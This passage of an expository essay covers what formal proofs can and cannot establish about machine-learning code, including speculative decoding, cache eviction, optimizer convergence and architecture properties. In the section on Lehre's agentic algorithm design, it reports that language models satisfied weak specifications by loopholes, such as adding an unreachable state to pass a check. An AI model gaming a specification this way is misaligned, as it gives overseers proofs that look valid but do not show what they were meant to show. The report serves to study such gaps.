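The researchers therefore had to test by experiment whether Certigrad trained good models. They used it to train a small image model with Adam, a standard optimizer, and compared the training run with one for the same model in TensorFlow. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

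TorchLean closes some of these gaps. George and colleagues prove that backpropagation returns the exact derivative for any network built from supported operations, as long as each operation has a correct derivative rule. The proof needs an extra condition for functions with a corner, such as ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU's slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it, so it has no derivative at zero.

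TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, which lets proofs account for rounding. This arithmetic is very slow to run. In one experiment with a neural controller, it took about 1,212 seconds to complete a stage that took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean can use fast GPU kernels instead, but then their agreement with the formal definitions is an assumption that people may test but haven't proved.

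A published formula such as Adam's is an exact specification for any program that implements it. A machine-designed optimizer, however, may have no definition except the code that a search produced. A checker could confirm that a faster version of that code does the same thing, but not that the optimizer is worth using.

### Eighty-nine algorithms as proofs

Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAssumption*, used AI agents to write 89 algorithms as proofs that Lean can check. Of these, 26 are for speculative decoding, 44 for cache eviction and 19 for weight pruning. They reduce the time or memory needed to run a trained model and play no part in training it. But like optimizers, they are short pieces of machine-learning code that people normally judge by benchmarks.

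For each of these fields, a language model reads the algorithms and proposes a specification, which the researchers call a contract. The contract must state a problem that every algorithm in the field provably solves. One agent then turns an algorithm's code into mathematical definitions, line by line, and proves that the code meets the contract. Another agent translates the definitions and proof into Lean. The researchers accept a proof only if Lean checks it with no gaps.

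The agents work from the code that produced the benchmark scores and use the published paper only as a guide to the assumptions. A separate test confirms that the definitions cover every line of code that could affect the output. Otherwise, Lean might verify an idealized algorithm while the benchmark measured a different program.

### The speculative decoding contract

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token normally takes a full pass through the model, which computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities. Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through a large model (the target) by having a small, fast model (the drafter) propose several tokens, which the target then checks in a single pass. The specification requires the output to have exactly the distribution that the target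 would have produced alone.

The proof for a single token is short. Let p(x) be the target's probability for token x, and q(x) the drafter's. The drafter proposes a token, and the program accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

A token can come out in two ways:

1. *Accepted.* The drafter proposes x with probability q(x), and the program accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). The product is min(p(x), q(x)).
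2. *Drawn as a replacement.* Let β be the total of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, so the program rejects with probability 1 − β. The amounts max(0, p(x) − q(x)) are the same as p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), and they also add up to 1 − β. Token x therefore comes out this way with probability (1 − β) × (p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))) / (1 − β), which is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)).

The two probabilities add up to p(x). If p and q are identical, the program never rejects, and the first alone gives p(x).

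With a vocabulary of three tokens, the numbers might look like this:

| Token | Target, p | Drafter, q | Accepted | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| fish | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Drawing the replacement from p itself would be a mistake. The program rejects 30% of the time, so "cat" would come out with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

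The proof holds however good or bad the drafter is. A machine could have designed the drafter, and nobody would need to understand it, because a bad drafter only wastes time. For this one use of a learned model, verification alone gives about as much assurance as it does for a sorting routine.

The researchers extend the argument from one token to a block of drafted tokens, and then to text of any length. They assume exact arithmetic and independent random draws, and the proof doesn't cover every stopping rule. They also prove exactness for eight published decoders, including five previously claimed to be exact without proof.

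The speedup, however, has to be measured, because the chance α that a drafted token is acceptable varies with the models and the text. If α were the same and independent for every token, and the drafter proposed γ tokens at a time, one pass of the target would yield 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ tokens on average, or about 2.8 when α is 0.7 and γ is 4. The researchers' own decoder was slightly faster than SVIP, the published decoder it was based on, when it handled one request at a time, but 11.7% slower with 32 at once.

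### The cache eviction contract

A language model stores two lists of numbers for each token it reads, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For long texts, this KV cache takes up gigabytes of memory. Eviction algorithms save memory by deleting the entries that seem least useful. Unlike speculative decoding, eviction can change what the model writes, since a later question may depend on a deleted entry.

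Sadalski and colleagues write that, for this field, a proof can show that an algorithm "uses less memory". Their instructions to the agents rule out any claim about quality. A poor eviction rule could easily meet such a contract, because deleting the thousand most useful entries frees as much memory as deleting the thousand least useful.

The way the researchers choose a contract makes this almost unavoidable. They would ask for a new contract if any algorithm in the field couldn't meet the proposed one, so the contract has to accept weak published algorithms along with strong ones. For example, their proofs cover both SnapKV and KVGrad. On RULER, a benchmark of questions about long texts, SnapKV averaged 24.7 out of 100 and KVGrad averaged 74.1. These averages cover two models and six compression levels, with the algorithms choosing what to delete before the model saw the question. SnapKV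 scored zero when a Llama model's cache was cut to a sixty-fourth of its size.

A stricter contract that required the model's answers to stay the same for every text and question would rule out most of the deletions that make eviction worthwhile, because a question might be about anything in the text. As with file compression, how much an algorithm can safely discard depends on what people use it for.

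Weight pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, has the same difficulty. The zeros are easy to count, but their number doesn't determine how well the pruned model works. Removing half the weights of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.68 to 6.78 with the best method and to 17.26 with the simple method of removing the smallest weights.

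The AutoAssumption system also designs new algorithms. It changes one assumption of a published algorithm, derives new code and writes a new proof, which Lean checks before any benchmark run. It produced 290 variants of 26 published algorithms, and 125 of them scored higher than the algorithm they came from. One of these variants averaged 75.7 on RULER, higher than any published eviction algorithm the researchers ran. The proofs could not have distinguished it from the other variants, because those also had proofs.

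### Fourteen injected bugs

Sadalski and colleagues also compared how well proofs and benchmarks catch bugs. They took five eviction algorithms with checked proofs and wrote 14 faulty versions, each with one realistic bug. The bugs included keeping one entry too many or too few, skipping a layer of the network, and reversing a ranking. As controls, they made five harmless edits, such as changing a comment.

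They then used Lean to check each version against the original algorithm's proof, and ran each version on 200 RULER questions with two models at two levels of compression. Lean rejected all 14 faulty versions and accepted all five controls. But in 26 of the 56 benchmark runs with a bug, the score was at least as high as the original's, so even treating any drop in score as a warning would have missed the bug in those runs.

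Some of the bugs were too small to affect the benchmark score. Others raised it by making the program keep more of the cache than its memory budget allowed. The score doesn't include memory use, for which the contract sets an exact limit. A version that deletes nothing therefore answers the questions very well, even though it exceeds that limit.

This is good evidence that benchmarks miss bugs, but weaker evidence that proofs can detect a bad algorithm. The original proof describes the original code in detail, so any real change to what the code does may break the proof, even if the change is an improvement. The version with the reversed ranking failed because the proof specified the opposite ranking. If somebody had submitted it as a new algorithm with its own proof, it could have met a contract about memory.

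### What the proofs cannot include

The researchers acknowledge that they can't build a proof around training dynamics or the quality of a model's answers, because both depend on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands. They write that "only the benchmark measures them", and add that a person still has to confirm that the contract itself is right.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, similarly distinguishes proving that an output meets a stated specification from proving that it is right about the world. Proving the second would require a formal description of the world, which Koomullil doesn't attempt.

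Better proof tools will not remove this limit for optimizers, because a new optimizer has no existing output to match. People design it to produce different and better weights than the old one. By contrast, engineers can check a kernel against a slower program, backpropagation against the derivative, and speculative decoding against the target model.

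## Optimizers: what convergence theorems prove and what they leave out

A new optimizer has no existing output to match, but it could still satisfy a convergence theorem, which is a proof that an optimizer approaches a solution at a stated rate for every problem in a stated class. Some of these theorems are as exact as the specification of sorting, and machines already design optimizers to satisfy them. But neural network training mostly falls outside the classes they cover, and even within those classes, fast convergence doesn't guarantee a good model.

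### Four update rules

An optimizer is a short formula that the training program applies over and over:

```
Gradient descent    w ← w − η g

Adam                m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
                    v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
                    w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

Lion                u ← sign(β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g)
                    m ← β₂ m + (1 − β₂) g
                    w ← w − η (u + λ w)

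Muon                M ← μ M + G
                    W ← W − η orth(M)
```

In the first three, w is a single weight and g is its gradient. The step size η, also called the learning rate, was 0.05 in the first section's example.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in 2014, keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂, by default 0.9 and 0.999, set how much of each old average is kept at each step. Dividing m by √v makes step sizes more even between weights with large and small gradients, and ε, a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Both averages start at 0, so the original Adam also scales them up during the first steps.

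Lion stores only m, a running average of past gradients. It mixes m with the current gradient g and uses only the sign of the result, +1 or −1, so this part of the update moves every weight by the same amount. The term λw also pulls each weight slightly towards zero.

Muon, which Keller Jordan published in 2024, updates a whole matrix of weights W at once. G is the matrix of gradients, M is their running total, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade from M. A matrix stretches space by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and orth(M) keeps the directions but sets every factor to 1. For example, it turns the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1 into the identity matrix. Muon approximates orth(M) with a few matrix multiplications.

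In the one-weight network from the first section, the first gradient is −16. Gradient descent raises w by 16η. Adam divides 16 by the square root of 256, so it raises w by η. Lion also raises w by η, and Muon raises it by about η. If the gradient had been −0.001, Adam, Lion and Muon would have moved w just as far.

People derived gradient descent, Adam and Muon, but Chen, Liang and colleagues found Lion through a program search, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). The search started from a version of Adam, made random edits to the program and kept those that trained small models well. Lion is a simplified version of the resulting program, which did not look much like the tidy rule above. The unsimplified program took the arcsine of the gradient and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that it overwrote before using. Instead of using a sign function, it divided a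 number by the square root of its own square. One line mixed two quantities with the weights 1.109 and −0.109. Combined with the line before it, this amounts to a running average that keeps 99.7% of its old value at each step.

### The classical guarantee

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares means minimizing a function with both properties.

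By a standard theorem, if gradient descent with step size 1/L starts at x₀ and takes N steps, it reaches a point x_N where

f(x_N) − f(x*) ≤ L ‖x₀ − x*‖² / (2N)

Here x* is a point where f is smallest, and ‖x₀ − x*‖ is its distance from the starting point x₀. The theorem holds for every L-smooth convex function that has a minimum, regardless of the number of weights.

The simplest such function is f(x) = Lx²/2. Its gradient is Lx, so each step of gradient descent takes x to x − ηLx = (1 − ηL)x. Repeated steps shrink x towards the minimum at 0 if the factor 1 − ηL is between −1 and 1, which happens when η is between 0 and 2/L. If η is above 2/L, x jumps back and forth across the minimum and lands further away each time.

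The loss of the one-weight network, (2w − 6)², is a parabola of this kind with L = 8 and its minimum at w = 3, so the limit on the step size is 0.25. With a step size of 0.05, the distance to 3 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step, from 2 to 1.2 and then 0.72. With a step size of 0.3, the factor is −1.4, so w goes from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92.

The same limit appears for functions of many weights. For any L-smooth function, convex or not, a step of gradient descent satisfies

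f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − η (1 − ηL/2) ‖g‖²

If η is below 2/L, the amount subtracted is positive, so every step lowers the function until the gradient is zero.

A guarantee like this can serve as an exact specification because it passes all three tests from the first section. Its statement involves no dataset, a proof can settle whether a given optimizer meets it, and it is sufficient for someone who only wants to minimize smooth convex functions in few steps.

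### AutoOPT

*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, August 2026) describes AutoOPT, a system that designs optimizers to such specifications. AutoOPT builds on performance estimation, a technique that finds the exact worst case of an optimizer over a class of functions.

For one step of gradient descent, we can see what this involves by hand. Let R be the distance from the start to the minimum. Two functions turn out to be the hardest. One is the parabola, which punishes steps that are too long. The other is a parabola near the bottom and a straight slope further out, which punishes steps that are too short. The table shows how far above the minimum each leaves the optimizer, as a multiple of LR²:

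| Step size | Parabola | Parabola with straight sides | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/L | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/L | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1.5/L | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.8/L | 0.320 | 0.109 | 0.320 |

The best single step is therefore 1.5/L. For a step of 1/L, the exact worst case is 0.167, a third of the standard theorem's bound of 0.5.

With more steps, a computer has to find the worst function. There are infinitely many candidates, but in N steps an optimizer only encounters the function's values and gradients at a few points. For any two of these points x and y, a smooth convex function must satisfy

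f(x) ≥ f(y) + ⟨∇f(y), x − y⟩ + ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖² / (2L)

where ∇f is the gradient and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Conversely, any finite list of values and gradients that satisfies this for every pair of points comes from some smooth convex function. The computer can therefore search over short lists of numbers instead of over functions, which is a type of problem that standard solvers handle well.

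The solver also returns a weight for each inequality. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding the results gives the bound on the worst case, so the weights amount to a proof of that bound.

To design an optimizer, the computer varies the step sizes too, searching for an optimizer and its proof together, which is much harder. Kim and colleagues let each step use all earlier gradients, which gives 325 step sizes for 25 steps. They wanted the gradient after N steps to be as small as possible in the worst case. The solver found designs for every N from 1 to 25 and certified that those for N = 1 to 5 were the best possible.

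A language model then looked for a formula behind these tables of numbers. It found one that works for every N, rewrote the optimizer so that it needs little memory, and wrote a proof. The proof's conclusion is that

‖∇f(x_N)‖² ≤ ϖ⁴ L² ‖x₀ − x*‖² / (N + 1)⁴

where ϖ is the lemniscate constant, about 2.622, which comes from the length of a curve shaped like a figure eight. After 100 steps, the bound is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ times L²R², compared with 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ for gradient descent with step size 1/L. Earlier work had shown that no method of this kind can beat the 1/N⁴ rate. AutoOPT's optimizer improves the constant in front of it by a factor of about 1.35.

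The final check was a 7,384-line Lean proof. The researchers then confirmed that its formal statement matched the one in their paper. Most of the work ran on a laptop and a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription. AutoOPT also found a formula for a second optimizer, which people had known only as a list of numbers for up to five steps.

For a single step, AutoOPT's first optimizer is gradient descent with a step size of √2/L, or about 1.41/L. The best step size for lowering the function's value is 1.5/L. Even in this simple setting, the best optimizer depends on which quantity is used in the specification.

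Someone with a smooth convex problem could use AutoOPT's optimizer without following the proof, just as they could use a machine-found sorting routine. So some optimizers do have exact specifications. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AutoOPT doesn't handle stochastic optimization, so it can't design optimizers for network training, which relies on randomly sampled gradients.

### Runtime proofs for black-box algorithms

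In October, Lehre (2026) went further in *Agentic Algorithm Design* by having language models propose randomized algorithms and prove how fast they are, without running them against each other. These are black-box algorithms, which get no gradients. They submit a string of n bits, receive a score, and choose the next string. The runtime is the average number of strings an algorithm submits before it finds one with the highest possible score.

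The model first defines its algorithm in Lean and proves that it has basic properties, such as using the scores. It then defines a potential, a number that reaches 0 when the algorithm submits a best string. If the potential starts at 1 and falls by at least 0.01 per query on average, the expected runtime is at most 100 queries. The model has to prove that the potential falls at such a rate from every state the algorithm can reach.

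To test whether the models could do more than repeat known results, Lehre invented a problem in which the bits stand for points on a hidden ring. The aim is to select as many points as possible without selecting two neighbours. A standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many queries because the scores lead it away from the answer. The model's algorithm selects two points at a time to identify neighbours, colours the points alternately around the ring, and submits all the points of one colour. Lean checked that the algorithm's runtime grows no faster than n².

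Of 15 runs with frontier models, 12 ended in a complete proof. One of those proved a bound no better than that of random guessing. In two others, the algorithm used queries to learn the structure of the problem and then solved it by exact computation, which the definition of runtime doesn't include. An early version of the pipeline also required that the algorithm differ from random guessing in at least one state, and a model could satisfy this by adding a state that the algorithm never reached. In each case the specification was too weak, like the one for sorting that doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

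The proven bounds can also be far from the true runtime. On a simple problem where the score depends on how many bits match a hidden string, one model reinvented a standard algorithm and proved a runtime bound of order n³, where n is the number of bits. The true runtime is of order n log n. For 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, the bound is a billion queries and the true runtime is about 7,000. Choosing between algorithms by their proven bounds would therefore sometimes mean choosing the slower one.

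### Adam's failed proof

The original Adam paper included a convergence proof for convex problems. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed with a very small example that the proof was wrong.

The example has a single weight x between −1 and 1. The loss cycles through three functions, Cx, −x and −x, where C > 2. If C is 3, the gradients are 3, −1 and −1, and the three losses add up to x, which is lowest at x = −1. Gradient descent reaches this point because each cycle moves x by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 times the step size.

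Reddi and colleagues set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. Once v has settled into a repeating pattern, each cycle moves x as follows, in multiples of the step size:

| Gradient | √v | Adam's move | AMSGrad's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68 | −0.35 |

The large gradient is the informative one, but Adam divides it by a large √v. By the time the small gradients arrive, the large one's contribution to v has mostly decayed, so each small gradient moves x almost as far as the large one did. Adam therefore drifts to x = +1, the worst available point.

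The faulty proof assumed that η/√v never grows from one step to the next, but in the example it nearly triples within each cycle. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest √v so far. With this change the assumption holds, and x moves in the right direction.

The low β₂ makes the example easier to follow, but Adam can also fail with higher values. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam doesn't converge to the optimum. In one test with the more usual values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the gradient was 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the worst point. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) notes that presenting the examples in random order doesn't help either.

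People kept using Adam despite the counterexample. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, gave the counterexample paper a best paper award in 2018 and the Adam paper its test-of-time award in 2025. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that the developers of GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek all used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The counterexample covers these values because 0.9 is less than √0.95, which is about 0.97.

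Zhang and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by the order in which the problem and the constants are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fixed β₁ and β₂ and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails with those values, whereas developers tune the constants to a problem they already have. For a fixed problem, Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam converges if β₂ is above some threshold and β₁ is below √β₂. The threshold is higher when each gradient comes from a smaller sample of the data. They also proved that Adam can diverge to infinity if β₂ is too small.

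This theorem covers Adam as people use it much better than the old one did, but it is still far from a specification for training. The threshold depends on constants that describe how the gradients behave at every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can determine these just by inspecting a large network. The theorem also requires a step size that shrinks over time. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves that without this, Adam fails to converge even on simple quadratic problems. Adam converges to a critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the solution may be poor. If the examples pull the weights in different directions, it reaches only the neighbourhood of such a point.

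### Step sizes that the theorem forbids

The classical guarantee also fails to describe gradient descent itself when training a network. A parabola has the same curvature L everywhere, but the curvature of a network's loss varies with the weights. The greatest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness. By the classical reasoning, training should become unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

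In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness as networks trained and found that it kept rising until it reached 2/η. The weights then began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, as they would on a parabola, and the loss jumped. But the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss kept falling over longer periods, though it went up and down from step to step. When the researchers cut the step size partway through a run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit. They found the same pattern in a range of architectures, including a small language model.

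A step size small enough to satisfy the theorem makes training very slow. For one image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the path that training follows when the steps are tiny. To stay below the limit throughout, the step size would have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a step size of 0.16.

The theorem is still true, but its precondition, in Hoare's sense, fails. The proof assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the step size, and this doesn't hold at any practical step size. Cohen and colleagues also tried a textbook rule that keeps resetting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness, so that every step lowers the loss. It did clearly worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

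These experiments used the whole dataset to compute every gradient. When each gradient is computed from a random sample of the data, as is usual, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps still lead to lower sharpness.

Theorists have since been working on this regime. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function on which training behaves the same way and proved why the sharpness ends up just below 2/η. Their proof covers a large region around the solution of that one function. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) continues this work and cites a convergence proof for the regime, also from 2026. Such results may eventually give the classical theorem a precondition that real training runs meet.

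### Same loss, different models

Even if someone proved a sharp convergence rate for real networks, it wouldn't rank optimizers the way developers do. A worst-case rate describes the hardest function in a class, and the networks people train may be nothing like it. AMSGrad has a guarantee on convex problems where Adam can fail, so by the classical standard it should have replaced Adam. It also did as well as Adam or better in small experiments by Reddi and colleagues, but developers stayed with Adam because it works on their problems.

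A more basic gap appears even on a smooth convex problem where every theorem applies. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x + w₂x², and there is a single example with input 2 and correct answer 6. The loss is zero whenever 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 6, which many pairs of weights satisfy.

If both weights start at 0, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. Gradient descent therefore moves w₂ twice as fast and ends at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 1.2. Lion, without weight decay and with a step size that shrinks towards zero, moves both weights equally and ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Adam ends there too.

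All three have solved the problem perfectly by the standard of a convergence theorem. But for the input 3, the first model outputs 12.6 and the second outputs 12. The second is right if the data follow the rule x + x², but if they follow the rule 3x, the right answer is 9 and both are wrong, the first by more. Convergence to zero loss doesn't distinguish the two models, because they differ only on inputs they weren't trained on. A specification for training would have to include those inputs, and it would then depend on data.

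### Weak conditions in optimizer searches

Some searches for new optimizers include a weak mathematical check. In *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2022) discard a candidate unless its update points roughly the same way as gradient descent's. They feed each candidate random numbers in place of gradients and require the average cosine of the angle between the two directions to exceed a threshold, such as 0.15.

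This condition is exact, needs no training data, and removes many useless formulas before any training is done with them. But it ignores step length. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.3 passes with a perfect cosine of 1 but still diverges on the one-weight network. Wang and colleagues call the condition necessary and choose among the remaining candidates by training models.

Marfinetz (2025) used no such condition in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*. The search combined existing formulas at random and kept the combinations that trained small image models best. It counted a run as diverged, and scored it −1, if the loss went above 50 or stopped being a valid number. The winning optimizer adds 0.73 times the sign of the gradient to 3.63 times Adam's update, and Marfinetz acknowledges that it has no convergence guarantee.

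### Learned optimizers with a safeguard

The best counterargument is that an optimizer doesn't need its own proof if a method that has one monitors it. The idea comes from work on learned optimizers, in which the update rule is a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs changes to the weights. Nobody can prove much about such a network, and Wang and colleagues note that learned optimizers often do poorly on tasks even slightly different from those they trained on.

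A safeguard deals with this by computing two candidate steps, one from the learned optimizer and one from a proven method, such as gradient descent with step size 1/L. In a simple version, the program takes the learned step only if it lowers the loss at least as much as the proven step would. Otherwise it takes the proven step.

For example, suppose the one-weight network is at w = 1, where the loss is 16, and the fallback is gradient descent with a step size of 0.05. The fallback would move w to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76. If the learned optimizer proposes 2.5, where the loss is 1, the program accepts the proposal. If it proposes 5, where the loss is 16 again, the program rejects the proposal and moves w to 1.8.

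The guarantee follows from the inequality for a single step of gradient descent. With step size 1/L, the fallback lowers an L-smooth loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), where g is the gradient, and the program always does at least as well. The total decrease can't exceed f(x₀) − f*, where f* is the lowest value the loss can have. So at some point in the first N steps, the squared gradient norm must be no larger than 2L(f(x₀) − f*)/N.

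This guarantee holds whatever the learned optimizer proposes, even if the optimizer is broken or malicious, so nobody needs to understand how it works. The same is true of the drafter in speculative decoding.

In training, though, the check is harder to carry out. Computing the loss over the whole dataset at every step would take far too much computation, and a step can lower the loss on a small random sample by chance without lowering it on the whole dataset. The guarantee also needs a value for L. A strict check would reject every step that raises the loss, and the experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that such steps help make training fast. A looser check could allow the loss to rise for a while, for instance by comparing it only once every hundred steps, but this would weaken the guarantee.

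Even when the check works perfectly, it guarantees only the fallback's convergence rate. People use a learned optimizer because they expect it to be faster than gradient descent, but the proof doesn't show that it is. The guarantee would still hold if the program rejected every proposal, and training would then be slower than with gradient descent alone because of the time spent computing the rejected proposals.

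The safeguard also does not guarantee the quality of the trained model, because it uses only the training loss. In the example with two weights, the optimizer could still finish at either solution, since both have zero training loss.

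## Architectures and training procedures: what can be proved about them

People can state some properties of an architecture exactly and prove them before training. Many of these proofs hold for every setting of the weights, so, unlike most convergence theorems, they apply to the networks people train in practice. But each proof rules out only a particular defect, and a network with none of these defects can still be useless.

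### Causality

A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position in a text. Its architecture therefore has to be causal, meaning that the output at each position depends only on the inputs up to that position. If the output also depended on the next token, the model could copy the answer during training. Its loss would fall almost to zero, but it would write new text poorly because the next token wouldn't exist yet.

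A running average is causal. It turns 2, 4, 6 into 2, 3, 4, and changing the last input to 12 leaves the first two outputs at 2 and 3. Subtracting the average of the whole sequence from each number is not causal, because the last input affects the first output. This operation turns 2, 4, 6 into −2, 0, 2, but 2, 4, 12 into −4, −2, 6.

One way to test for causality is to change the later inputs and see whether any earlier output changes, but this can miss a leak. Suppose a layer outputs x_t + a × x_{t+1} at position t, where a is a weight that starts at 0. Designers often start new connections at 0 to avoid disturbing the rest of the network. A test before training would find no leak, but training would then change a and create one. A proof can rule out such leaks because it is based on which inputs appear in the formula for each output, whatever the weights are. The proof can be done one layer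 at a time, since a stack of causal layers is also causal.

### Equivariance

A layer f is equivariant to a transformation T if f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. One example is a layer that acts on four numbers arranged in a ring. It multiplies each number by a, multiplies the number before it by b, and adds the two. With a = 1 and b = −1, it turns 0, 0, 5, 0 into 0, 0, 5, −5. If we move the input one place to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 5, the output is −5, 0, 0, 5, which is the old output moved one place to the right. The layer is equivariant to this shift for any a and b because it uses the same formula at every position. Image networks use larger versions of this layer, called convolutions, to treat an object much the same way wherever it appears.

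A proof can establish that a network has a symmetry, but not that the task does. Whether the symmetry is desirable depends on the data. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network that always gives the same answer for an image and its upside-down copy can't tell those digits apart. The same symmetry could be useful for microscope images of cells, which have no right way up.

### Cost and signal size

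In a causal language model, attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, which makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for n tokens. That is 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Other architectures, such as Mamba2, update a fixed-size summary once per token, so their computation grows only in proportion to n.

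Both growth rates follow from counting operations. The design that needs less computation also has a limit that can be proved by counting. There are more 20,000-bit strings than 16,000-bit summaries, so some strings must share a summary, and the model can't repeat all of them correctly. How much this matters depends on how often people ask the model to repeat long passages exactly.

Depth causes a different problem. If each layer multiplies the size of a signal by 1.1, then after 100 layers the signal is about 13,800 times as large. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal is left. Many architectures include normalization layers, which rescale each list of numbers to a standard size. The output of such a layer is provably bounded in size, whatever the weights in earlier layers.

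A layer can lose information about its input even when it preserves the signal's size. For example, a layer that replaces each of two numbers with their average turns both (2, 0) and (0, 2) into (1, 1), and no later layer can recover the original input. Mathematicians describe this loss with rank, the number of independent directions in which the signals vary. Here the rank falls from 2 to 1.

*Transforming Rank* (2026) analyses how the parts of a standard network block prevent such a collapse. One part, the skip connection, adds the block's input to its output, which gives the gradient a path around the part of the block that reduces rank. Designers introduced skip connections to stop gradients from vanishing and made the block wider to give it more capacity, and the explanation in terms of rank came later.

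A block that returns its input unchanged satisfies all these conditions. It is causal, equivariant to every transformation, preserves both size and rank, and takes almost no compute. But a language model made only of these blocks would predict each token from just the one before it. It could learn that "York" often follows "New", but it couldn't use any earlier words in the sentence. *Transforming Rank* describes a tradeoff between preserving rank and composing layers, and this block is the extreme case because it preserves its whole input without computing anything.

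### Universal approximation

We could exclude the do-nothing block by requiring the architecture to be able to compute a wide range of functions. Universal approximation theorems are about this ability. In the classical version, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any error ε above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output is within ε of f everywhere in the region.

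For a function of one variable, the construction is simple. As before, ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The combination

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

is a triangular hat that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2. By adding hats of different heights, narrowed and placed side by side, a network can connect any set of points with straight lines. To approximate x² between 0 and 1 with points a distance h apart, the largest error is h²/4, so 50 segments give an error of at most 0.0001.

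The theorem excludes some architectures. A stack of linear layers can only compute a linear function, however many layers it has, so it can't approximate the absolute value of x. But nearly every serious candidate meets the theorem's conditions. One hidden layer is enough if the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) is continuous and isn't a polynomial, so ReLU, sine and arctangent all qualify. Theorists have also proved versions for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and for networks with built-in symmetries. Knowing that two transformer variants are both universal therefore doesn't help a developer choose between them.

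Even for one architecture, the theorem doesn't establish most of what a developer needs to know. The network it guarantees may be too large to build. With ten inputs instead of one, a grid with 50 segments in each direction has about 10^17 cells. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the right weights. A network that can approximate every function can also approximate one that is right on the training examples and wrong elsewhere, so universality gives no reason to expect good answers on new inputs.

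### Auditing an architecture

The most direct attempt to turn such properties into a design method is *Axiomatic Atlas* (Guo and Matusik, 2026). It is a checklist of four kinds of requirement:

- Information flows through the network without bottlenecks.
- Components stay responsive to their inputs.
- Signals survive many layers of processing.
- Information survives when parallel pathways merge.

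Merging two pathways by addition can lose information. If one pathway carries 3 and the other carries 5, the sum is 8, which could also have come from 2 and 6. Keeping both numbers avoids the loss but makes the next layer wider.

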